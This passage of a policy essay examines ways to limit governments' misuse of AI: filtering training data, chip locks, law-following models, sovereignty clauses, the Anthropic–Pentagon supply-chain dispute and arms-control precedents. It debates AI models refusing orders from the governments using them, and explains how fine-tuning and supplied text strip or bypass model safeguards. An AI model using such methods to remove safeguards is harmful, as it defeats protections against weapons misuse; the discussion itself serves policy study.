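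Governments could use early access to look for new kinds of attack as well as flaws in existing software. Generous and colleagues want American national laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents on problems of military importance. They estimate that agents could spend a few hundred dollars generating and testing a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers, and much encryption depends on factoring being hard. Almost all the methods would fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. If the laboratories searched first, they might have time to warn officials before similar models became widely available. The proposal would bring money to the laboratory where Generous and colleagues work, and nobody knows how often such a search would find anything useful.

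Counts of discovered flaws don't show whether early access reduces successful attacks. Researchers would need to compare break-ins at organisations that had early access with break-ins at similar organisations that didn't. A fair comparison would be difficult because the companies that developers choose for early access are likely to have better security teams already.

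## Designing AI that is less useful for wrongdoing

Stronger defences can defeat an attack whatever tools the attacker has, but designers can also make the tools less useful to a wrongdoer. Nuclear engineers call this "proliferation resistance" and try to design reactors and fuel that would be slow, expensive or conspicuous for a government to use for a bomb. Many research reactors, for example, once ran on uranium enriched to around 90%, which is suitable for weapons. Engineers developed denser fuels that let many of these reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 20%. A government that diverted this fuel would have to enrich it further, which takes time and gives inspectors something to notice, though a government with a secret enrichment plant could still enrich it for a bomb.

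AI designers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, build limits into chips, or train models to refuse certain orders. How much each measure helps depends on which term it changes in the temptation inequality, s × B > K + p × C, and on whether it still works once someone else has a copy of the weights.

| Measure | Term it changes | When someone else has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Raises K, because the wrongdoer has to supply the missing knowledge | Works until someone retrains the model or gives it the missing text |
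| Safeguards added after training | Lower s, because the model refuses or answers badly | Cheap to remove |
| Limits built into chips | Raise K, and raise p if the chip keeps records | Work on chips with intact locks |
| Training a model to obey the law or respect sovereignty | Lowers s, because the model refuses to help | Cheap to remove |

None of these measures reduces B, the gain from success, so a government that expects a very large gain will still be tempted.

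### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model learns from hundreds of millions of documents. If the developer removes those about a subject such as enhancing viruses before training, the model should learn little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for listed terms such as "pathogen" and approves any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass. A small AI classifier then reads the rest and discards those that are actually about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, including many harmless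 ones.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards, and tested them on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was multiple-choice and could overstate a model's knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second test that didn't show the choices together. On the second test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

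#### Comparison with safeguards added later

Developers usually add safeguards after training, by teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests or by disrupting how it processes dangerous topics. The knowledge mostly remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can recover it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. One of the best, called circuit breaking, lost its effect even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A company adapting an open-weight model for its own business could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

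The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand.

The main weakness of filtered models is that they can use information they never learned if someone includes it in the request. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped here, so combining it with filtering works better than using either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

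States can exploit this weakness more easily than novices can. A novice has to find the right papers and recognise that they are relevant, but a weapons laboratory already has the papers and people who understand them. Any government could also do the fine-tuning, since each of the experimental attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless substitute text they used and the test that went with it cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

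A sum like that could stop an individual but not a government. In the worked example of a government that expects to gain 10 from misuse, K would have to rise from 10 to more than 20 before misuse was no longer worthwhile. If each unit stood for $1 million, another $200,000 would raise K only to 10.2.

#### Later results

Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which let them keep the harmless parts of a mixed text. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.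 When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, though it may not continue in models hundreds of times larger. The ratio also measures only what the model learned by accident, so it greatly overstates the computing power needed by an attacker who deliberately taught the model medicine.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that after an inexpensive adjustment, a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* relearned the material almost as well as an unfiltered one. The attacks were short, at about 300 steps, and the researchers repeated each only three times. If the result holds up, a filtered model still lacks the knowledge when the developer releases it, but under a skilled attack that protection may not last much longer than other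 safeguards.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), also describes a mixed record for filtering. It had little effect in one test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science and less well on narrow topics or general habits such as producing abusive text. The review concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome.

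Developers might also separate dangerous knowledge instead of discarding it. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to suppress a topic during training, describes a related method that confines the topic to particular weights, which the developer can later remove. A company could in principle give the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish the reduced one. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest giving trusted users of hosted models access to a database of the missing information.

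Filtering would have done little to prevent most of the state misuse described in Anthropic's reports. The Malian platform, the Iranian case-management system and the Chinese briefings on dissidents needed good programming, translation and summarising, which are the main skills honest customers pay for. Hacking knowledge is nearly as difficult to filter, because defenders need to know how attacks work. Filtering is most promising for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few users would miss it.

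### Limits built into chips

Retraining a filtered model requires chips, so chips that could run only approved models would protect the filter from tampering. Scher lists this idea among 28 ways to verify an international agreement on AI research.

In one possible version, the manufacturer would store a secret key in the chip, and a regulator would issue a signed list of approved models. Before running a model, the chip would calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them, and check it against the list. A retrained model would not match and so would not run. The chip could also use its key to sign a record of each job, which would make the records hard to fake. Inspectors could then check which models the owner had run without reading the owner's data.

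Such a chip would be a nuisance for honest businesses, which often retrain their models and would need approval for each new version. It would also miss much misuse, because a model's fingerprint stays the same when a ministry that was approved to use it for checking tax returns starts using it to identify dissidents.

Some of the parts needed to build restrictions into AI chips already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip supports confidential computing and can issue a signed report on its own state, which cloud customers use to check that their data is safe. Complete systems are further off. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposed family of mechanisms that could, among other things, prevent chips from producing AI with certain abilities. They cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

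Commercial experience also suggests caution. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the next year outsiders had found a way around the limit on others.

#### The owner has the chip

A lock on a rented chip is fairly easy to protect, because the cloud company keeps the chip in its own building. But someone who owns chips can take one to a laboratory, open it with specialised equipment and ruin several while learning how. Designers can add tamper seals, like those proposed for location checks, and give every chip a different key so that someone who extracts one key can't unlock the other chips. These measures make each chip expensive to unlock, but the designer has to anticipate every method of attack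 for as long as the chip remains useful.

The delay then depends on how many chips must be unlocked. Suppose a technician needs a day to unlock one. The 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, would take one technician about two months. The 10,000 chips at the low end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model would take 27 years, or 100 days for a team of 100. Locks could therefore obstruct a large training run while barely delaying a government that only wants to run a stolen or published model. They would not affect chips sold before the locks existed, or chips that a country makes itself.

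American nuclear weapons already have locks, called "permissive action links", which prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. But Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals, such as a disobedient officer, and not the military as a whole. The government holds the codes, so it can still use the weapons. Limits on AI chips would likewise fail to restrain a government that owned the chips and also controlled the list of approved models.

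### Models that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and several other legal researchers proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. They want AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order it. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, out of conscience or fear of prosecution. A government that replaced these officials with fully obedient AI would no longer face this resistance.

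In the Malian case, a model that reliably followed Malian law would have refused to remove the warrant check from the surveillance platform. The consultant would have had to remove it by hand or find another model, perhaps with little trouble, but the platform would have been more likely to keep some legal protection.

Even a well-designed model would often lack the facts it needs to judge whether a request is lawful. It can't check with the court whether a judge signed an order, and an official could upload a forged one. A dishonest user could also split the work into pieces that each look lawful, as the Iranian and Yemeni users did.

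#### A government that changes the law

A government can get around an AI model designed to follow the law by repealing the relevant law. A ruler who governs by decree could do this within hours. But repeal may take time and attract attention, especially in a country with an independent parliament and press, where opponents can use the debate to stop the change.

Many oppressive governments wouldn't need to change their laws, because those laws already allow what they want to do. Iranian law gives the security services wide powers over critics of the government. Claude refused some of the security services' requests, so a model that did whatever Iranian law permitted might have been more useful to them.

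Designers could respond by requiring the model to follow international human rights law as well, but someone would have to decide what broad treaties mean in a particular case, and governments disagree about that. Designers could instead make the model follow the law as it stood when they released it, but the model would then also ignore a democratic parliament's later reforms. Either way, they would be making political choices that a simple duty to follow the law was supposed to avoid.

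#### A government that trains its own model

Training models to follow the law does not constrain a government that builds one without that training. The training is also unlikely to survive in a stolen or published model, because people with the weights can remove it as they can other safeguards. Some governments might still want law-following AI, for the same reason they want locks on nuclear weapons. A president worried about a coup or a corrupt police chief would benefit from AI that refuses illegal orders from subordinates. Law-following AI is therefore most useful in states where the leadership broadly accepts the law but individual officials might not.

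### Respect for other countries' sovereignty

Patell and Guest propose a limit that doesn't depend on the user's own law. They want the United States to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI developers' model specifications, which set out how a developer intends a model to behave. Developers train their models to follow these specifications, with imperfect results. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter.

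Patell and Guest think a clause could help reassure rivals that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if Americans could get around the clause fairly easily. The government could strengthen this reassurance by requiring a public process to change the clause, letting only a few people use models without it, and auditing any version with the clause removed.

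A much more ambitious version would guarantee that no American model ever helped to violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest see serious obstacles to this:

- Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and the model might help to build a successor without the clause.
- Rivals would have to check both the models they knew about and whether the United States had secret ones.
- A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that weapons designers use.

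They also warn that a technique for fixing a model's principles permanently could fix bad principles just as well as good ones.

A government could avoid the clause without changing any law, by ordering a classified version that omits it or training its own model. The clause lowers s in the inequality only for users who have to use the restricted model, such as a foreign government with a commercial account or an official without special permission.

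The clause would also do nothing to limit how a government treats its own citizens. Sovereignty has traditionally protected governments from outside interference, so a model that gave it great weight might refuse to help exiles organise against a dictator while helping the dictator's police. The clause would be more relevant to Russian espionage in Ukraine, but states have never agreed on whether spying violates sovereignty, so the model's designer would have to decide.

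### When the user is the designer's own government

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an AI company can hold its own government to limits that the law does not impose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, describes how it began. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

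#### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a model that might refuse to work during an operation, and officials feared that such a refusal could cost lives. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms.

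Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers are the Pentagon's supply chain. His list of excluded uses is broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion.

The objection that nobody elected Anthropic is also stronger here than when the company chooses its customers, because this decision affects how the country defends itself.

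#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. After an appeals court ruled for the government in September, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

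The best argument for the limits themselves is that "lawful" may permit too much. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when a government would have needed thousands of analysts to study everyone's records, so the expense protected people in addition to the law. A model that does the work cheaply removes that protection without a vote. A company that refuses can preserve it while Congress decides, but has no authority to make the refusal permanent.

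#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government under the first law, calling the designation "illegal and baseless" and finding that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

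On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had meant any harm. It also decided that Hegseth acted because the company rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

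The majority in the ruling held that Anthropic's training of Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. That holding could affect every measure that relies on a model's behaviour. A limit trained into a model lasts longer than one in a contract because a customer can't simply ignore it, but under this ruling it is also a reason to exclude the supplier. A law-following model might meet the same objection. It would seem to allow all lawful uses, as the Pentagon asked, but commanders would be unlikely to want a model that could refuse uses their lawyers consider lawful.

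The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now also be a supply chain risk. The comparison is fair if both sides know about the limit when they sign the contract, but weaker if a model refuses unexpectedly, because the military can't plan around that.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products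 out of its contracts.

#### What the limits achieved

Anthropic's refusal to consent could not stop the government from doing what it wanted by other means, since the Pentagon had also awarded AI contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

The two prohibitions were also narrow. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays Al Jazeera's claim that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Neither prohibition would obviously have ruled out that use. A model that respected other countries' sovereignty would presumably have refused, which suggests it would be hard to persuade the Pentagon to accept a sovereignty clause.

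Refusing did not ruin Anthropic. The company says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in. Anthropic was also able to sue its government, and won one of its two cases, whereas a company in a country without independent judges would probably have to comply or close. Congress could write the limits into law, so that they bound the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

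## Norms, bargains and restraint between states

A legislature can limit what its own armed forces do with AI but can't bind every other government, so limits on states depend largely on what governments themselves decide. Nuclear history gives some reason to hope that they will choose restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it now, although Germany, Japan and many others could have built it. If those countries held back for reasons that also apply to AI, other governments may be able to strengthen those reasons even where they can't withhold chips or models.

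### Why some governments give up the bomb

In his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations. The first is security. A government wants the bomb when an enemy threatens it and loses interest when the threat fades. The second is domestic politics, since a weapons programme brings money to scientists and officers and can make a leader popular. The third is norms, meaning shared beliefs about how a respectable country behaves. France in the 1960s saw the bomb as the mark of a great power, but by the 1990s Ukraine could see giving up the Soviet weapons on its soil as a way to gain international standing.

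South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Several reasons could explain why it gave them up. Cuba had agreed to withdraw the troops that South Africa had fought in Angola, and the Soviet threat was fading. The white minority government was preparing to negotiate with its opponents and may not have wanted a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs. It also wanted to end the country's isolation. Because all these reasons favored disarmament, the case can't show which mattered most.

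In North Korea they favoured building a bomb. The government faced American forces in South Korea and lost its Soviet protector in 1991. Its leaders made the bomb a source of pride at home, and they had little trade or goodwill abroad to lose. North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985, but Allison and Herzog note that inspectors in the early 1990s struggled to verify that its declarations were complete. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. North Korean officials have since cited Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose leader was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. A government that expects the same outcome won't disarm to improve its reputation.

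These explanations suggest different remedies for AI misuse. If a government wants AI for espionage because it fears a neighbour, a settlement with that neighbour may help. If a security ministry wants AI because it would bring a bigger budget, foreigners may do better by supporting the courts and journalists who oppose the ministry. Repression is the hardest case for the security explanation because the government fears its own population, and no treaty with another state can remove that threat.

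Allison and Herzog also describe three ways of pursuing a bomb, drawn from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A "hedging" government builds up civilian technology and postpones the decision about weapons, a "hiding" government works in secret, and a "sprinting" government races ahead openly. The better inspectors are at detecting cheating, the more attractive hedging becomes compared with hiding. With AI, almost every country that has programmers and a few dozen good chips is hedging, even if it doesn't intend to. A norm against particular uses of AI therefore has a better chance of working than a norm against having the ability to misuse it, which nearly every country would violate.

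### How taboos hold and how they fail

A taboo is a norm so strong that people stop treating an act as an option. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its battlefield opponents had none. She found that officials increasingly saw nuclear use as illegitimate and worried about how allies and the public would react. Other motives included fear of Soviet retaliation and doubts that the bombs would be much use against scattered troops.

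The American public may be less averse to using nuclear weapons than the record of non-use suggests. In a 2015 survey by Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid heavy American losses in a ground war. If the taboo restrains American leaders, it probably works more through officials, allies and military lawyers than through voters.

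Governments came to treat poison gas as a separate and shameful category of weapon, even though shells and bullets killed far more people in the First World War. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price gives much of the credit to an 1899 declaration at The Hague that singled out gas shells before anyone had used them in a major war. The declaration did not prevent gas attacks in 1915, and Germany could argue that it did not cover chlorine released from cylinders. But it gave people a standard for condemning the attacks. Armies in Europe largely refrained from using gas in battle in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation also restrained them.

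Syria shows how the taboo can fail. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. Under an American threat of air strikes and Russian pressure, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its government had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after joining. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, but Russia protected its ally by vetoing an extension of the investigation. The disarmament deal also left a gap because it could not require Syria to give up all its chlorine, which cities need to treat their water.

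The Soviet Union broke the taboo on biological weapons in secret. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which it could do because the convention included no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Concern for their reputation evidently led Soviet leaders to hide the programme but not to stop it. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the Brookings collection, notes that governments have still not found a workable way to verify the convention.

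A norm can restrain governments only if people can recognise the forbidden act and notice when someone commits it, and if the offender has a reputation worth protecting. Measurement can sometimes make violations easier to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the result against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know of no comparable test that would show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

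### Does AI misuse have a recognisable act?

Misuse of AI covers many acts, and some would be far easier to forbid than others.

| Act | Would people agree that it crossed a line? | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Probably not, since the software is secret |
| Letting a weapon choose and attack people without approval | Partly, since governments dispute how much human control is enough | Rarely, since the same drone may work either way |
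| Shutting down a hospital by hacking it with AI | Yes | They would see the damage, but perhaps not the AI |
| Developing a biological weapon with AI | Yes | Often not before a leak or an attack |
| Tracking critics at home with AI | No, since it overlaps with ordinary policing | Sometimes, through leaks or developers' reports |
| Publishing a model that gives expert help with such weapons | Yes, if governments first agree on a test | Yes, at once |

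The lines on attacking hospitals and using biological weapons are clear because governments have already condemned both, whatever tools the attacker uses. A separate rule about AI would add little and might cause harm, since an accused government could deny using AI instead of answering for the attack. Diplomats would do better to say plainly that the existing rules still apply when an attacker uses AI.

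Surveillance software, like chlorine, has both legitimate and harmful uses. Police may use the same software to find a kidnapper or a journalist, and governments disagree about which critics count as criminals. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring a court order before anyone compiles a file on a person. Inspectors could ask to see the orders, but only in countries that admit inspectors.

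Publishing a dangerous model is the easiest act to notice, because it happens in public and on a known date. A norm against publishing would restrain the government or company that supplies the model, but it would not affect models that governments keep for themselves. Developers would resist the norm because open-weight models have many honest users.

Reputation seems to matter to some of the governments in Anthropic's reports. Emirati officials took great care to hide their part in the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, which suggests they feared exposure. North Korea has much less reputation to lose. Publishing evidence of misuse will therefore probably do more to restrain governments that want trade, investment and invitations to summits than to restrain the governments that others fear most.

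### Benefits in return for restraint

Governments can also offer each other benefits in return for restraint. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had the bomb promise to share that technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have neglected their promise on disarmament. That complaint gained force in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired.

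Belfield copies this bargain in his plan to let only well-regulated countries import the best chips. His proposed International AI Agency would help member countries gain access to AI and share its benefits, and check that their developers follow safety rules. It would begin by bringing together national institutes that already test advanced models. Governments would then agree on safeguards for the agency to monitor, and eventually try out data centre inspections.

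Some of the monitoring could be fairly unobtrusive. Belfield describes a proposal for national regulators in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Belfield acknowledges that his plans make much less sense if training stops depending on huge clusters, for example because methods improve or developers learn to train across many small sites.

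#### Does sharing build capacity for misuse?

Critics of the nuclear bargain object that peaceful technology can help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller disagreed in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes attract attention and make sanctions more damaging. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on what a supplier shares and whether it can stop sharing it.

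We can see this for AI in the worked example of temptation, where a government gains 50 on average from misuse, spends 10 on the capability and loses 30 on average because it has a 30% chance of being punished. Now suppose other countries offer it benefits worth 40, which end if they catch it misusing AI.

| What changes | Calculation | Expected gain from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 50 − 10 − 30 | 10 |
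| Benefits worth 40 end if it is caught | 50 − 10 − 30 − 12 | −2 |
| The shared technology also halves the cost of the capability | 50 − 5 − 30 − 12 | 3 |
| The benefits can't be taken back | 50 − 10 − 30 | 10 |
| The benefits can end, but the chance of being caught is only 10% | 50 − 10 − 10 − 4 | 26 |

Benefits offered to a state deter misuse only while others can detect the misuse and withdraw the benefits. Giving a state model weights fails as a deterrent because no one can take them back. Chips are better, since a supplier can refuse to provide the next generation, and hosted access is better still, because a supplier can end it the same day. But governments will hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign country can switch off, a risk Anthropic's customers learned about in June 2026. A supplier could reassure them by promising to cut off access only after an independent body has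 found a breach.

Suppliers can also choose benefits that are hard to misuse. Medical services built on AI, help with defending hospitals against hackers, and training for regulators would be valuable to a poor country but of little use to its secret police. Qi Haotian warns in the Brookings collection that a policy of pure restriction could widen the technological gap between rich and poor countries, and calls instead for help in building up regulators and institutions.

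The bargain suits governments that want development more than they want to misuse AI. A ruler whose survival depends on watching his opponents is unlikely to give up that surveillance for better hospitals. Belfield's inspectors would also look for large training runs, so they could approve a country whose police were using a small model to follow journalists.

### When fear creates the temptation

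How much a government values misuse depends partly on what it fears. A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival has a much stronger reason to steal the rival's models or sabotage its data centres, and may even go to war. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reduce this fear through a strategy they call restraint, which means showing that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other governments. The strategy is meant to protect the United States, since a preventive war would be disastrous even for the winner.

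American officials' denials of any such plans may not be enough. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as part of American state power, although a private company had achieved it. They also give two reasons why present good behaviour may not reassure a rival. Powerful AI could make the United States so strong that it no longer feared the consequences of breaking its word. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because power changed what the current leaders wanted.

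#### Costly signals

Economists call private assurances cheap talk because a liar can give them as easily as an honest person. A costly signal is more believable because it is an action that would be burdensome for someone with bad intentions. Patell and Guest find that the most familiar kind, spending money or effort up front, works badly here.

Suppose, for example, that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to an American government that means no harm. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain the same 50, plus 200 once it had dominated them. The dangerous government would therefore accept any loss that the harmless one would accept to look harmless. The same is true of costs spread over many years, such as the upkeep of a joint research centre, if the government must pay them whatever it does later.

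A signal works better if the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 200. A public promise creates a penalty because breaking it damages the country's reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries might also be too weak by then to punish the United States.

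Their more unusual idea is for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow with a third party. It would lose the assets if it broke its commitment and get them back if it kept it. It would be hard to find assets valuable enough to matter to a country that powerful AI might have made enormously rich, and hard to persuade Congress to hand them over.

#### Why partial reassurance may be enough

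These obstacles are greatest if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but in practice it will be unsure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible, a 60% chance that the United States gets it first, and a 60% chance that it would then destroy its rivals. The rival's overall chance of being destroyed this way is 18%. If American signals halve the last probability to 30%, the overall chance falls to 9%, and a rival that would risk war over a 15% chance would hold back. If the rival were certain about the first two points, the same signals would reduce the overall chance only from 60% to 30%, and it would still attack.

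The reassurance also needn't last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to feel safe only until then. Regular talks can help show that American intentions haven't changed and let the United States find out whether its rivals believe this. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

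This strategy addresses great powers' fear of each other's future AI. It offers little to a small state that wants current AI for espionage or repression, unless that state fears an American attack. Iran, which the United States had bombed and was at war with in 2026, would find an American promise of restraint very hard to believe.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

#### Declarations and autonomous weapons

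Governments have found it easiest to agree on general declarations about their own armed forces. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and dozens of countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. China also declined to endorse a similar document at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At a further summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. These declarations aren't legally binding, so a country loses little by signing and faces no penalty for breaking them.

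The UN talks on autonomous weapons aim for firmer rules, but they take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its members last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995, and countries that wanted to ban cluster bombs did so through a separate treaty in 2008.

A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text calls for states to "develop" an agreement over the next two years (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The text does not specify whether that agreement will be binding. The conference president expects the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian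 law already prohibits and which it permits subject to regulation.

Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The countries that build the most advanced weapons were less keen. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian's coverage, says Russia obstructed the talks from the first day. The United States also resisted a binding treaty, though diplomats said its delegates had tried to find a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force.

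China and Iran, on the other hand, said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Their statements are weak evidence of how they would behave. A government can support a rule because it wants to follow it, because the rule is too narrow to affect it, or because it expects a rival to take the blame for refusing. In 2018 China proposed a definition of the weapons to be banned that almost no real weapon would meet. Among other conditions, the weapon had to be impossible to switch off once it had started.

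Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of AI misuse. It might have banned the Russian freelancers' drone swarm, which could attack people without human approval, but it would not have applied to the surveillance systems in Mali and Iran.

#### Washington and Beijing

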